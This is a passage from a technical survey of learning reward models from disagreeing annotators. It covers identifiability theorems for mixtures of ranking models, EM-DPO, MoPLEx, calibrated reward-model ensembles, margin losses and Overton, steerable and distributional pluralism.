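| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Rank B first | 0% | 50% |

Two populations of annotators can produce the same anonymous votes on pairs even though response B is nobody's favourite in one and the favourite of half the annotators in the other. With nine responses, there are 181,440 different populations in which half the annotators hold one ranking and the other half hold its reverse, and all of them would produce 50/50 votes on every pair.

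This failure requires exact balance. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that votes on pairs almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry components over five or more responses. They call such a model generically identifiable, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore have zero probability of being an exception. Counting equations makes the result plausible. Five responses give ten vote shares, and the mixture has nine unknowns: four score differences for each component and one weight. Four responses give only six vote shares for seven unknowns.

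The theorem assumes that the developer knows every vote share exactly. If two groups have exactly opposite scores and make up 51% and 49% of the population, every vote share lies between 49% and 51%, and the developer can learn about the groups only from differences within that range. Estimating one vote share with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 250,000 votes on that pair, while preference datasets rarely have more than five votes per pair.

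### Four responses, three at a time

Rankings of three responses separate the two populations in the table, but they can fail to separate populations when there are four responses. Li and colleagues give an example. Suppose A is a good answer in prose, B is a good answer in a bulleted list, C is a poor answer in prose, and D is a poor answer in a bulleted list. In one population, half the annotators prefer prose throughout (A, B, C, D) and half prefer lists throughout (B, A, D, C). In the other, half prefer prose for good answers and lists for poor ones (A, B, D, C), and half prefer the opposite (B, A, C, D).

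| Responses ranked | Consistent tastes | Tastes that switch |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | half ABC, half BAC | half ABC, half BAC |
| A, B, D | half ABD, half BAD | half ABD, half BAD |
| A, C, D | half ACD, half ADC | half ADC, half ACD |
| B, C, D | half BDC, half BCD | half BCD, half BDC |

The populations give the same results on every set of three options. They differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three contains both pairs. A ranking of all four options would distinguish the populations, and so would two votes from the same person, one on A against B and one on C against D.

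These annotators never make mistakes. If each group were instead a Plackett-Luce component that favoured each response over the next by 100 to 1, the populations would differ slightly. People would pick C as the best of A, C and D 0.01% of the time in the consistent population and 0.5% of the time in the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that choices from sets of three generically identify two such components over four or more responses. But to use this result here, a developer would have to infer people's tastes from their rare mistakes and trust that those mistakes follow Luce's rule exactly.

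### The 2k − 1 theorem

Complete rankings can also be too short. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of $k \ge 2$ Plackett-Luce components over $m$ responses is not identifiable if

$$m \le 2k-1.$$

Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and four groups need at least eight.

Their proof uses components in which one response has its own weight and the others share a weight. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the position of the special response, so $m$ numbers describe each component. When $m$ is smaller than $2k$, the lists of numbers for $2k$ components are linearly dependent. Zhao and colleagues find a dependence with $k$ positive and $k$ negative coefficients. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation and rescaling gives two different mixtures of $k$ components with the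 same distribution over rankings.

For two components and three responses, their formula gives this example.

| Mixture | Share of annotators | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In both mixtures, A comes first in 52.0% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Since B and C have equal weights in every component, each of the six possible rankings is as probable under one mixture as under the other. The two mixtures therefore predict rankings equally well, but a developer cannot tell from the rankings whether some people dislike A, because only the second mixture contains a group that does.

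The theorem shows that short rankings are not enough to identify the components, but it does not show that longer ones are. Zhao and colleagues prove that four responses are enough for two components and conjecture that $2k$ are enough for any $k$. They also prove generic identifiability for $m \geq 6$ responses if $k$ is at most $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$, which allows two components for six responses and six for eight. They apply the theorem to Gormley and Murphy's study of Irish voters, which fitted four components to rankings of five candidates. Neither identifiability result covers that case, so a different set of voting blocs might fit the ballots equally well.

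### Mallows components and partial rankings

Mallows mixtures are easier to recover when developers have complete rankings. If all components share one known dispersion below 1, a mixture is defined by its weights on the possible central rankings. There are as many central rankings as observable rankings, so the developer has one equation for each unknown weight. A determinant that Zagier computed for a physics problem shows that these equations always have a unique solution. Plackett-Luce mixtures have no such finite list of possible components, because the item weights that define each component vary continuously.

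Unknown dispersions make the problem harder. Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2014 that complete rankings identify two Mallows components, and gave an efficient algorithm to find them. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (Liu and Moitra, 2018) extended this to any fixed number $k$ of components, if each differs enough from the others and from the uniform distribution. The guarantee also requires at least $10k^2$ items, which is 40 for two components and 160 for four. No prompt in an ordinary preference dataset has that many ranked responses.

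Even when the groups are identifiable, finding them can take an impractical amount of data. Liu and Moitra construct mixtures of $k$ groups for which any algorithm needs at least $(1/\mu)^{2k-1}$ rankings to learn each group's distribution over rankings to within $\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest error in the probability of any event. For four groups and an error of 0.1, that is ten million rankings.

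Annotators often give only part of a ranking, such as their top two responses or the order of a few responses from a longer list. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extends the $2k-1$ theorem to such data. If annotators report at most their top $l_1$ responses from the full list or rank subsets of at most $l_2$ responses, a mixture of $k$ groups is not identifiable when $l_1 + l_2 \le 2k-1$. If no annotators rank subsets, $l_2 = 1$. Adding responses to the list does not make the mixture identifiable if each annotator still ranks too few of them.

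For two Plackett-Luce groups and at least four responses, they prove that any one of these is enough:

- everyone's top three responses in order
- everyone's top two in order, plus votes on all pairs
- the favourite from every set of two, three and four responses
- complete rankings of every set of four

### One choice from three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about three responses. In their model, known features describe each response, such as its relevance and style, and an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)$. The weights $\theta$ vary between annotators with density $f(\theta)$. The chance that a random annotator picks $y_1$ from $n$ responses is

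$$\int \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y_i)}}\, f(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

As in the reversal example, if half the annotators have weights $\theta$ and half have $-\theta$, the votes on every pair split 50/50 whatever $\theta$ is. More generally, since $\sigma(t) - \tfrac12$ is an odd function of $t$, the vote shares depend only on the difference $f(\theta) - f(-\theta)$. Even if infinitely many annotators each vote on one pair, we can therefore learn how much more common each taste is than its exact opposite, but not how common either is.

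A third response supplies the missing information. Suppose one group scores three responses $d$, 0 and $-d$, and an equally large group scores them $-d$, 0 and $d$. Both groups choose the middle response with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d}+e^{-d}},$$

which is 33% for $d = 0$, 24% for $d = 1$ and 12% for $d = 2$. The stronger the opposed tastes, the less often anyone picks the compromise.

The general result, from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues, is that one choice per annotator from three or more responses determines the whole distribution $f$ under three further conditions. Very large weights must be rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution; the features must vary freely, including around zero; and annotators' tastes must be independent of the prompts and responses they see. Randomly assigning prompts to contractors satisfies the last condition, but users who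 write their own prompts may break it.

The phrase "the necessity of ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle is too strong, because Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied pairs from one person can also determine that person's weights. This requires at least as many pairs as features, and their equation uses the person's probability of choosing each response, which a single vote does not supply.

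### Why three can be enough and also too few

Even complete rankings of three responses cannot identify two groups under the $2k-1$ theorem, but a single choice from three responses can identify any number of groups under the theorem of Fox and colleagues. Both results are correct because the theorems rest on different assumptions about how responses are related.

Zhao and colleagues consider one fixed set of responses and let each group give each response any score, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues consider many sets and let a group's weights on the features determine its scores for all of them. If A is one step more detailed than B and C, and scores rise in proportion to detail, then each group's weights for A, B and C in the two mixtures also predict its choices when one response is two steps more detailed than the other two. The first mixture predicts that 62% of annotators will choose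 the more detailed response and the second predicts 68%, so the new responses can distinguish the two mixtures even though the original three could not.

This works only if the reward is linear in the chosen features. If people like more detail only up to a point, their choices between responses one step apart in detail do not determine their choices between responses two steps apart, and the ambiguity can return. A neural reward model learns its own features, and its reward need not be linear in any feature a developer can name. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the extension to such models as an open question.

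### EM-DPO

The same researchers developed EM-DPO, which combines expectation-maximization with direct preference optimization. It trains $K$ copies of a language model, one for each supposed type of annotator. The expectation step uses all of an annotator's judgements together. If $\eta_k$ is the current share of type $k$ and $P_k(v_{ij})$ is the probability that copy $k$ gives to annotator $i$'s judgement $j$, then the probability that the annotator belongs to type $k$ is

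$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(v_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(v_{ij})}.$$

The maximization step then uses these probabilities as training weights, as in other mixtures.

Linking judgements by annotator lets weak evidence about each annotator's type accumulate. Suppose there are two equally common types, and the first has a 60% chance of casting a particular vote while the second has a 40% chance. Seeing that vote makes it 60% likely that the annotator is of the first type. Ten such votes from the same annotator make it 98% likely.

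One experiment tested the claim about three responses. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice of the phrase that suited them best from a list of two or three. The table shows accuracy on pairs of phrases for each personality, using the trained model that suited it best.

| Training method | Personality 1 (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
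|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices among three options improved results for both opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. The gains were small compared with those from knowing the groups, and results for the third personality were slightly worse. Each choice among three options contains two pairwise preferences, so some of the improvement may come from more data. A comparison with twice as many choices between two options would have separated this effect from the one the theory predicts.

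The other experiment used polling data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 simulated users answered 32 questions in line with their country's poll results, and a randomly drawn alternative served as the rejected answer. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model and 74.0% for separate models trained using the true country labels. Because even knowing the true groups adds only one point, this experiment is a weak test of a method for discovering them. EM-DPO did separate preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin than the single model in all four countries.

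### Does MoPLEx add information?

Li and colleagues designed MoPLEx with the $2k-1$ theorem in mind. Their UltraFeedback rankings (four responses, four groups) and Persona pairs (twelve groups) are much shorter than the theorem requires, so the algorithm adds generated responses to the bottom of each ranking.

The MoPLEx paper offers a proof that adding generated responses makes the mixture identifiable if the algorithm adds at least $k$ of them and no two have the same score within a component. But the proof considers every ranking in which any $m$ responses take the top $m$ places, so it relies on how often one generated response comes first and another comes second. Because the algorithm always places generated responses last, this never happens in the MoPLEx data, and the proof solves for the groups using frequencies that were never observed.

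The added responses carry no information about annotators. Two different populations can produce the same original rankings, as the two mixtures in the table of weights for A, B and C do. Adding the same generated responses to the bottom of every ranking leaves the two datasets identical, so no algorithm can tell the populations apart, however long the rankings become.

The fitted model has the same problem. When the generated responses always come last in the rankings, the best fit with unlimited data gives them scores so low that their contribution to the Plackett-Luce denominators disappears. This leaves the probabilities of the original short rankings, which for Persona come from a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

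The proof has another weakness. Even if annotators had picked their top $m$ responses from the longer list, the mixture would not be identifiable in general for either dataset. This follows from Zhao and Xia's theorem because $m + 1$ (5 for UltraFeedback and 3 for Persona) is smaller than $2k-1$ (7 and 23). Li and colleagues exclude the known counterexample, which has tied scores, by assuming that the generated responses have different scores within each component. They then infer that one response's score differs between all the components, but this does not follow from the assumption.

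One suggested improvement is to consider every position that a generated response could take in the ranking. This would avoid assuming that generated responses are always worse, but it would not help to identify the groups, because under Plackett-Luce the probabilities of all these positions add up to exactly the probability of the original ranking.

Lengthening the rankings did improve MoPLEx's accuracy, which has ordinary explanations. Extra examples of poor responses can help a network learn what a good response looks like. In Persona, they may also help each component detect the values that GPT-4 wrote into the preferred responses. A network that shares its parameters across thousands of prompts is also more constrained than the free scores in the theorem. Without generated responses, MoPLEx still outperformed the single models on UltraFeedback, so a mixture can be useful even when the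 $2k-1$ condition is not met.

Better evidence for long rankings comes from a synthetic test by the same researchers. Each response was a list of $k$ numbers, and group $c$ ranked responses by the $c$-th number. With three or four groups, a model trained on pairs assigned annotators to groups about as accurately as chance, even with 100,000 pairs. That is well below the best accuracy possible from one vote. With four groups whose preferences are unrelated, someone who knew every group's preferences could identify the voter's group from a single vote about 47% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Longer rankings raised the model's accuracy, but in this test the groups' preferences determined the whole order, so the extra positions were informative.

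### The cost of better data

Developers can collect longer rankings or link several judgements by the same person. Mao and Wu show that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 1$ linked votes per person are enough in principle to recover $k$ groups, and that one fewer is not always enough. The result assumes that each group has a fixed ranking or follows a Mallows model with a known dispersion shared by all groups, and that the sets of votes cover every combination of pairs.

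| Number of groups | Shortest ranking the $2k-1$ theorem allows | Linked votes per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 responses | 2 |
| 4 | 8 responses | 3 |
| 12 | 24 responses | 4 |

The columns are based on different models, Plackett-Luce for the rankings and Mallows for the votes, so a requirement in one cannot be converted into a requirement in the other. The table still shows that as the number of groups increases, the requirement for rankings grows in proportion, while the requirement for linked votes grows very slowly.

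Long rankings are tiring to produce, since sorting eight responses by comparing two at a time may take 16 comparisons, and sorting 24 may take at least 80. But Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked up to nine responses, which is enough for the theorem to allow four groups. Keeping such rankings whole would take no extra work compared with breaking them into unlinked pairs.

Asking annotators to choose from three responses takes less effort. Each annotator reads one more response than in a pairwise comparison but still makes a single choice, and the developer does not need to know who made it. However, the developer has to trust the linear model and its features.

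Annotator identifiers are easiest to collect when each person already judges many pairs. A random code is enough, without names or backgrounds, but it is useless if each person votes only once. Repeated votes on one pair show whether a person's preference is stable, but not which other preferences go with it, so each person must also judge different pairs. When annotators see different prompts, the reward model has to generalize each person's taste across prompts. The method also assumes that a person's taste stays the same throughout.

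## Ensembles of reward models matched to vote shares

It is hard to tell from anonymous votes on pairs of responses which groups of annotators exist. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) avoid having to find the groups. They train an ensemble, a small set of reward models whose weights add up to 1, only to reproduce the vote shares. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 60% of the weight should score that response higher. The method needs no annotator identifiers, and its reward models need not correspond to real groups of people.

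### Pairwise calibration

For reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$, the ensemble's predicted vote share is

$$\hat p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each model puts its whole weight behind the response it scores higher, however small the gap. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

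$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the population's vote share and the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting policy. The square root of $\varepsilon$ gives the size of a typical error, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means 10 percentage points.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Mean squared error |
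|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | 70% | 70% | – |
| One model with the order A, B, C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.113 |
| A, B, C (weight 2/3) and C, B, A (1/3) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.002 |
| A, B, C (60%), C, B, A (30%) and B, A, C (10%) | 60% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The third ensemble is perfectly calibrated, and the second comes close with only two models.

Halpern and colleagues aim to reproduce the vote shares without removing noise from them, so the ensemble treats random error as real disagreement. If every annotator preferred A to B but pressed the wrong button 30% of the time, a calibrated ensemble would have to give 30% of its weight to models that rank B above A, even though no annotator prefers B.

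### What the theorems guarantee

An ensemble with one reward model for every annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function. If each annotator has a consistent ranking of $m$ responses to one prompt, an ensemble needs at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ models to match every vote share, or 37 models for nine responses.

Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently find a perfect ensemble for every $m$, even from exact vote shares, unless P = NP, which would make every problem with easily checked solutions easy to solve. An efficient algorithm could also tell which sets of vote shares are possible. It could then be used to order items so as to break as few as possible of a list of demands such as "A before B", a problem known to be hard.

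Approximate calibration with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ requires at most $1/(4\varepsilon)$ models, rounded up, regardless of how many annotators, prompts or responses there are. The proof samples $k$ annotators at random, as in an opinion poll, and gives each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. On a pair with vote share $p$, the ensemble's estimate of $p$ has variance $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one choice of annotators does as well as the average, so 25 models can bring the root-mean-square error down to 10 percentage points, and eight can bring it down to about 18. This proof again shows that a good ensemble exists but doesn't give a way to find one.

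A calibrated ensemble could still include a model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues give each model a disagreement score, the chance that it and a random annotator prefer different responses in a random pair. For any number $b \ge 2$, they call a model an outlier if its score exceeds

$$b\,\Phi_{\min} + (b+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score any model could have. They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(b-1)$ of the weight, and that a developer can remove them all and keep the error below $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{b-1}\big)^2$. The removal requires no new votes, because it compares each model with the ensemble's own predictions.

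Suppose the best possible model disagrees with a random annotator on 5% of pairs and the ensemble's typical error is 1 point. With $b = 11$, outliers are models that disagree with annotators on more than 67% of pairs. They hold at most 10% of the weight, and removing them leaves a typical error of at most 11 points.

The theorem is much less useful when annotators disagree a lot. On the MultiPref dataset, the majority's share averages 63%, so any model disagrees with a random annotator on between 37% and 63% of pairs. The threshold for an outlier is then at least 74%, which no model can reach. The score also measures distance from the majority, so even where the theorem applies, the removed models could represent a real minority.

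The last theorem shows that if the developer samples enough comparisons, an ensemble's measured error will be close to its true error on new data plus a constant. The constant arises because a few votes estimate a vote share imprecisely. For example, four votes on a 60/40 pair add 0.06 to the expected squared error of any prediction. The constant doesn't change which ensemble is best, so minimising the measured error is still a sound strategy.

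The theorem's worst-case bound is very loose for large models. For eight reward models that are linear in 4,096 features, the width of the language model Llama-3-8B, the bound requires about 12 billion comparisons to guarantee a gap below 0.1. The largest dataset in the experiments has about 263,000 comparisons, so evidence that calibration generalizes has to come from held-out prompts.

### Adding one model at a time

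Fitting all the models and weights together would be too expensive, so Halpern and colleagues add models one by one. The first learns to match the vote shares, by minimising the squared difference between $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ and $p$. For each later model, they compute the residual $e = p - \hat p$, the part of the vote share that the current ensemble gets wrong, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(e - \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)^2\big].$$

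They then keep all the models fixed and refit the weights.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the residual $e$, so if the dataset lists each pair in random order, the average target for $\sigma$ is $\tfrac12 + e$. A pair that the ensemble already predicts correctly therefore has an average target of 50%, even though a residual of 0 looks like a target of $\sigma = 0$, which would favour the second response.

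In the example above, the first model learns the order A, B, C. It predicts 100% for A over B when the true share is 60%, so the residual is −0.4. The second model's target is therefore 10% for that pair, and 20% for each of the other two, so it learns C, B, A. Refitting gives the first model a weight of two thirds and the second a weight of one third. The ensemble now slightly overstates support for A over B and slightly understates the other two shares, so the third model learns B, A, C, and refitting produces the perfect ensemble in the table. The procedure may not reach a perfect ensemble on real data, because it never revises an earlier model.

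### Four datasets and a deterministic rival

Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. They compared each ensemble with the best possible deterministic reward model, which prefers the majority's choice in every pair. That model always predicts a vote share of 100% for the majority's choice, so its squared error on a pair is the square of the minority's share. Ensembles of two to four models had lower error than the deterministic model on held-out prompts from all four datasets, and adding models beyond about six helped little.

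The best deterministic model has an advantage over any trained model because it picks the majority's choice on every held-out pair, but its serious weakness is that it always predicts a 100% share for that choice. If the majority's share is $m$, its squared error is $(1-m)^2$, while predicting 50% gives an error of $(m-\tfrac12)^2$. The first error exceeds the second by $\tfrac34 - m$, so predicting 50% for every pair beats the best deterministic model whenever the majority's average share is below 75%.

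| Dataset | Pairs | Judges | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Advantage of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Ten reward models | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

Two models with exactly opposite preferences and equal weights predict 50% for every pair. An ensemble that had learned nothing about the responses could therefore easily beat the deterministic model on MultiPref, and would roughly tie with it on HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. Beating the deterministic model requires predictions much better than a constant 50% only on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. These comparisons use averages for whole datasets, and the held-out prompts may differ slightly.

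The researchers also tested whether the models in an ensemble differ by having each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the similarity between two models' rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 for MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 for Reddit TL;DR. The models clearly differ, but they would also differ if they had only fitted different random errors. Retraining a model on the same target with a new random seed would have shown how much of the difference is noise.

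The responses that each model scores highest suggest that the models differ more in style than in values. On whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models in one ensemble all gave their highest scores to cautious, neutral answers, which varied in length and emphasis. On the most difficult sport, the first and fifth models scored the same response highest.

### Was a probabilistic single score beaten too?

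Halpern and colleagues do not report the calibration error of a single Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, although its scores also yield probabilities. In an appendix, they treat a single reward model's output as binary and propose to judge it by how much more often it disagrees with annotators than the majority's choice would. But they trained the first model in each ensemble by fitting $\sigma$ of the score gap to vote shares, so they could have measured its calibration error without training another model. The experiments therefore do not show that an ensemble outperforms a single model whose output is treated as a probability.

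Which one does better depends on the vote shares. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In the example above, 60% for A over B and 70% for B over C imply 78% for A over C, not far from the true 70%. The best fit predicts 57%, 67% and 73% for these three pairs. The formula fits much worse in the earlier example, where response X beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%, and Y beats Z by 90% to 10%. The 60% for X over Y and 90% for Y over Z imply 93% for X over Z, but the true share is 60%.

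| Mean squared error | A, B and C | X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic model | 0.113 | 0.110 |
| Bradley-Terry trained on vote shares | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Best ensemble of two | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Best ensemble of three | 0 | 0 |

The single score removes most of the deterministic model's error in both cases. It is more accurate than two models in the first case but clearly less accurate in the second, where it also gets the majority between X and Y wrong.

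A theorem in *MiCRo* states that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when groups differ. The lower bound on its loss rises with the variance of the groups' average vote shares. But this error arises because the model has no information about which group cast each vote, and an ensemble trained on anonymous votes also lacks that information.

Thies and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from film and political rankings. Training a separate classifier for every pair of items gave well-calibrated pairwise probabilities, but converting them into one Plackett-Luce weight per item made them poorly calibrated. A model with one score per item can therefore misrepresent real opinions, though neither dataset contains chatbot responses.

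Halpern and colleagues have a reason to care about a reward model's order more than its probabilities. Under the usual penalised objective, a trained policy produces $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta} + \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

If the starting policy is equally likely to produce either response, a score gap of 0.41, which represents a 60/40 vote, leads the trained policy to produce the higher-scoring response 60% of the time when $\beta = 1$ but 98% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. With a weak penalty, a policy trained on one score behaves almost deterministically even if the reward model's probabilities are right. This is a good reason to compare policies, but the calibration experiments compared reward models.

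### Keeping one score and adding a margin

Other researchers keep a single score and use disagreement to decide how far apart two responses' scores should be. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes two ways to do this with a margin $m$, a number that is larger for stronger preferences:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

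The first method, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models, requires a larger gap, or margin, between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. When the scores are equal, training pushes them apart about 1.5 times as hard with a margin of 1 as with a margin of 0. The second method gives stronger preferences more weight in training.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied the first formula to datasets with one label per pair. They had Llama-3-70B judge each pair ten times and set the margin to 1 if all ten judgements agreed and to 0 if they split evenly. To test the result, they asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other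 44, it stayed at 0.80.

The gain is modest, and the comparison is between two guesses about a population, one based on ten samples from one language model and the other on three people's estimates. The margin also ignores which choice the judgements favour, so if all ten synthetic judgements contradict the recorded label, the margin is still 1 and training pushes harder towards the recorded choice. An evenly split pair has a margin of 0, but the loss still falls as the gap between its two scores widens. Using the 50% vote share as a soft label would instead pull the scores together.

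*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks which of two preferences is stronger, rather than collecting numerical ratings. The score gap for the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank whole comparisons by strength. Let $s_j$ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the $j$-th strongest of $k$ comparisons. Training maximises a Plackett-Luce probability,

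$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for a hypothetical comparison with a gap of 0, which always ranks last, so every actual gap should be positive. With only one actual comparison, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

On MultiPref, agreement among the four annotators served as the measure of preference strength. The resulting reward model scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 than a Bradley-Terry model that ignored strength, and it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match that model. Using annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference gave a gain of only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times did not help. The experiment is good evidence that vote counts can improve a single-score reward model. It does not show that ranking comparisons by strength works better than training on ordinary soft labels, because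 the Bradley-Terry model did not use the vote counts.

These methods interpret disagreement as a weak preference, so they cannot represent two firm camps either.

Vote counts can also set the target directly. *VPO* (2024) uses a Bayesian estimate of the vote share, which accounts for the number of voters. With a uniform prior, for example, a 3–1 vote gives a target of 67%, while a 300–100 vote gives 75%. But a closer fit to vote shares does not guarantee a better policy. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that soft labels improved on binary ones in DPO, but the methods that fitted the preference distribution best generated worse text than one that fitted it less closely.

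### First choices and whole rankings

Halpern and colleagues concede that an ensemble that matches the vote shares for every pair may still be wrong about which of several responses people like best. For A, B and C, more than one ensemble matches every pair exactly.

| | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A, B, C (60%); C, B, A (30%); B, A, C (10%) | A, B, C (30%); B, A, C (40%); C, A, B (30%) |
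| A over B | 60% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% |
| A over C | 70% | 70% |
| A first | 60% | 30% |
| B first | 10% | 40% |
| C first | 30% | 30% |

The most common favourite is A in the first ensemble and B in the second. Only rankings or choices from larger sets could show which ensemble is right.

Thies and colleagues define calibration for such data. A model is full-rank calibrated if, among the prompts for which it predicts a given distribution over rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. Sub-$k$ calibration applies the same test to the order of any $k$ items, so $k = 2$ covers pairs, and top-$k$ calibration applies it to the first $k$ places. Full-rank calibration implies both, but neither implies the other.

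Their counterexamples use three items. Suppose all six rankings are equally common, but a model gives a probability of 1/3 to A > B > C, 1/3 to C > B > A, and 1/12 to each of the others. It correctly predicts a 50% split on every pair, but it puts B first 17% of the time instead of 33%. A model that gives 1/3 each to A > B > C, B > A > C and C > A > B gets the first choices right, but it predicts that 67% prefer A to B instead of 50%.

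These definitions cover more of the ranking than pairwise calibration does, but they are less strict about individual prompts. Suppose annotators are unanimous on every pair and the dataset lists the responses in random order. A model that always predicts 50% is calibrated under Thies and colleagues' definition, because the first response wins half the time. Under Halpern and colleagues' definition, its error is 0.25, because they compare each prediction with the vote share on that pair. A developer who wants to know which prompts divide people needs the second kind of test.

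Thies and colleagues also tested the calibration of first-choice probabilities derived from reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. The benchmark designates the correct responses in advance, so this result concerns how well the models' confidence matches correctness and does not show whether they predict disagreement between people.

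Checking complete rankings soon becomes impractical as the number of items grows, so Thies and colleagues limited their tests to the rankings that made up 95% of the observations. They suggest checking pairs and top places before longer rankings.

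## Turning a distribution of preferences into a model's behaviour

A developer could know exactly how annotators rank the responses to a prompt and still not know which one the policy should give. Suppose a user asks, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" One response argues that it isn't (No), another argues that it is (Yes), and a third sets out both views (Both). If 70% of annotators rank them No, Both, Yes and 30% rank them Yes, Both, No, a mixture of two rankings describes the population perfectly but doesn't determine which response to give. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the representation of preferences, which determines which differences between people a system can use, from the mechanism that determines how those differences shape its behaviour.

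### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three aims for a model that serves people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The term "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user or developer selects. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

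| Aim | Response to the question about meat | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Both, for every user | Which answers people find reasonable |
| Steerable | No or Yes, depending on the perspective selected | Which perspective the user wants |
| Distributional | No 70% of the time and Yes 30%, at random | How common each answer is in the population |

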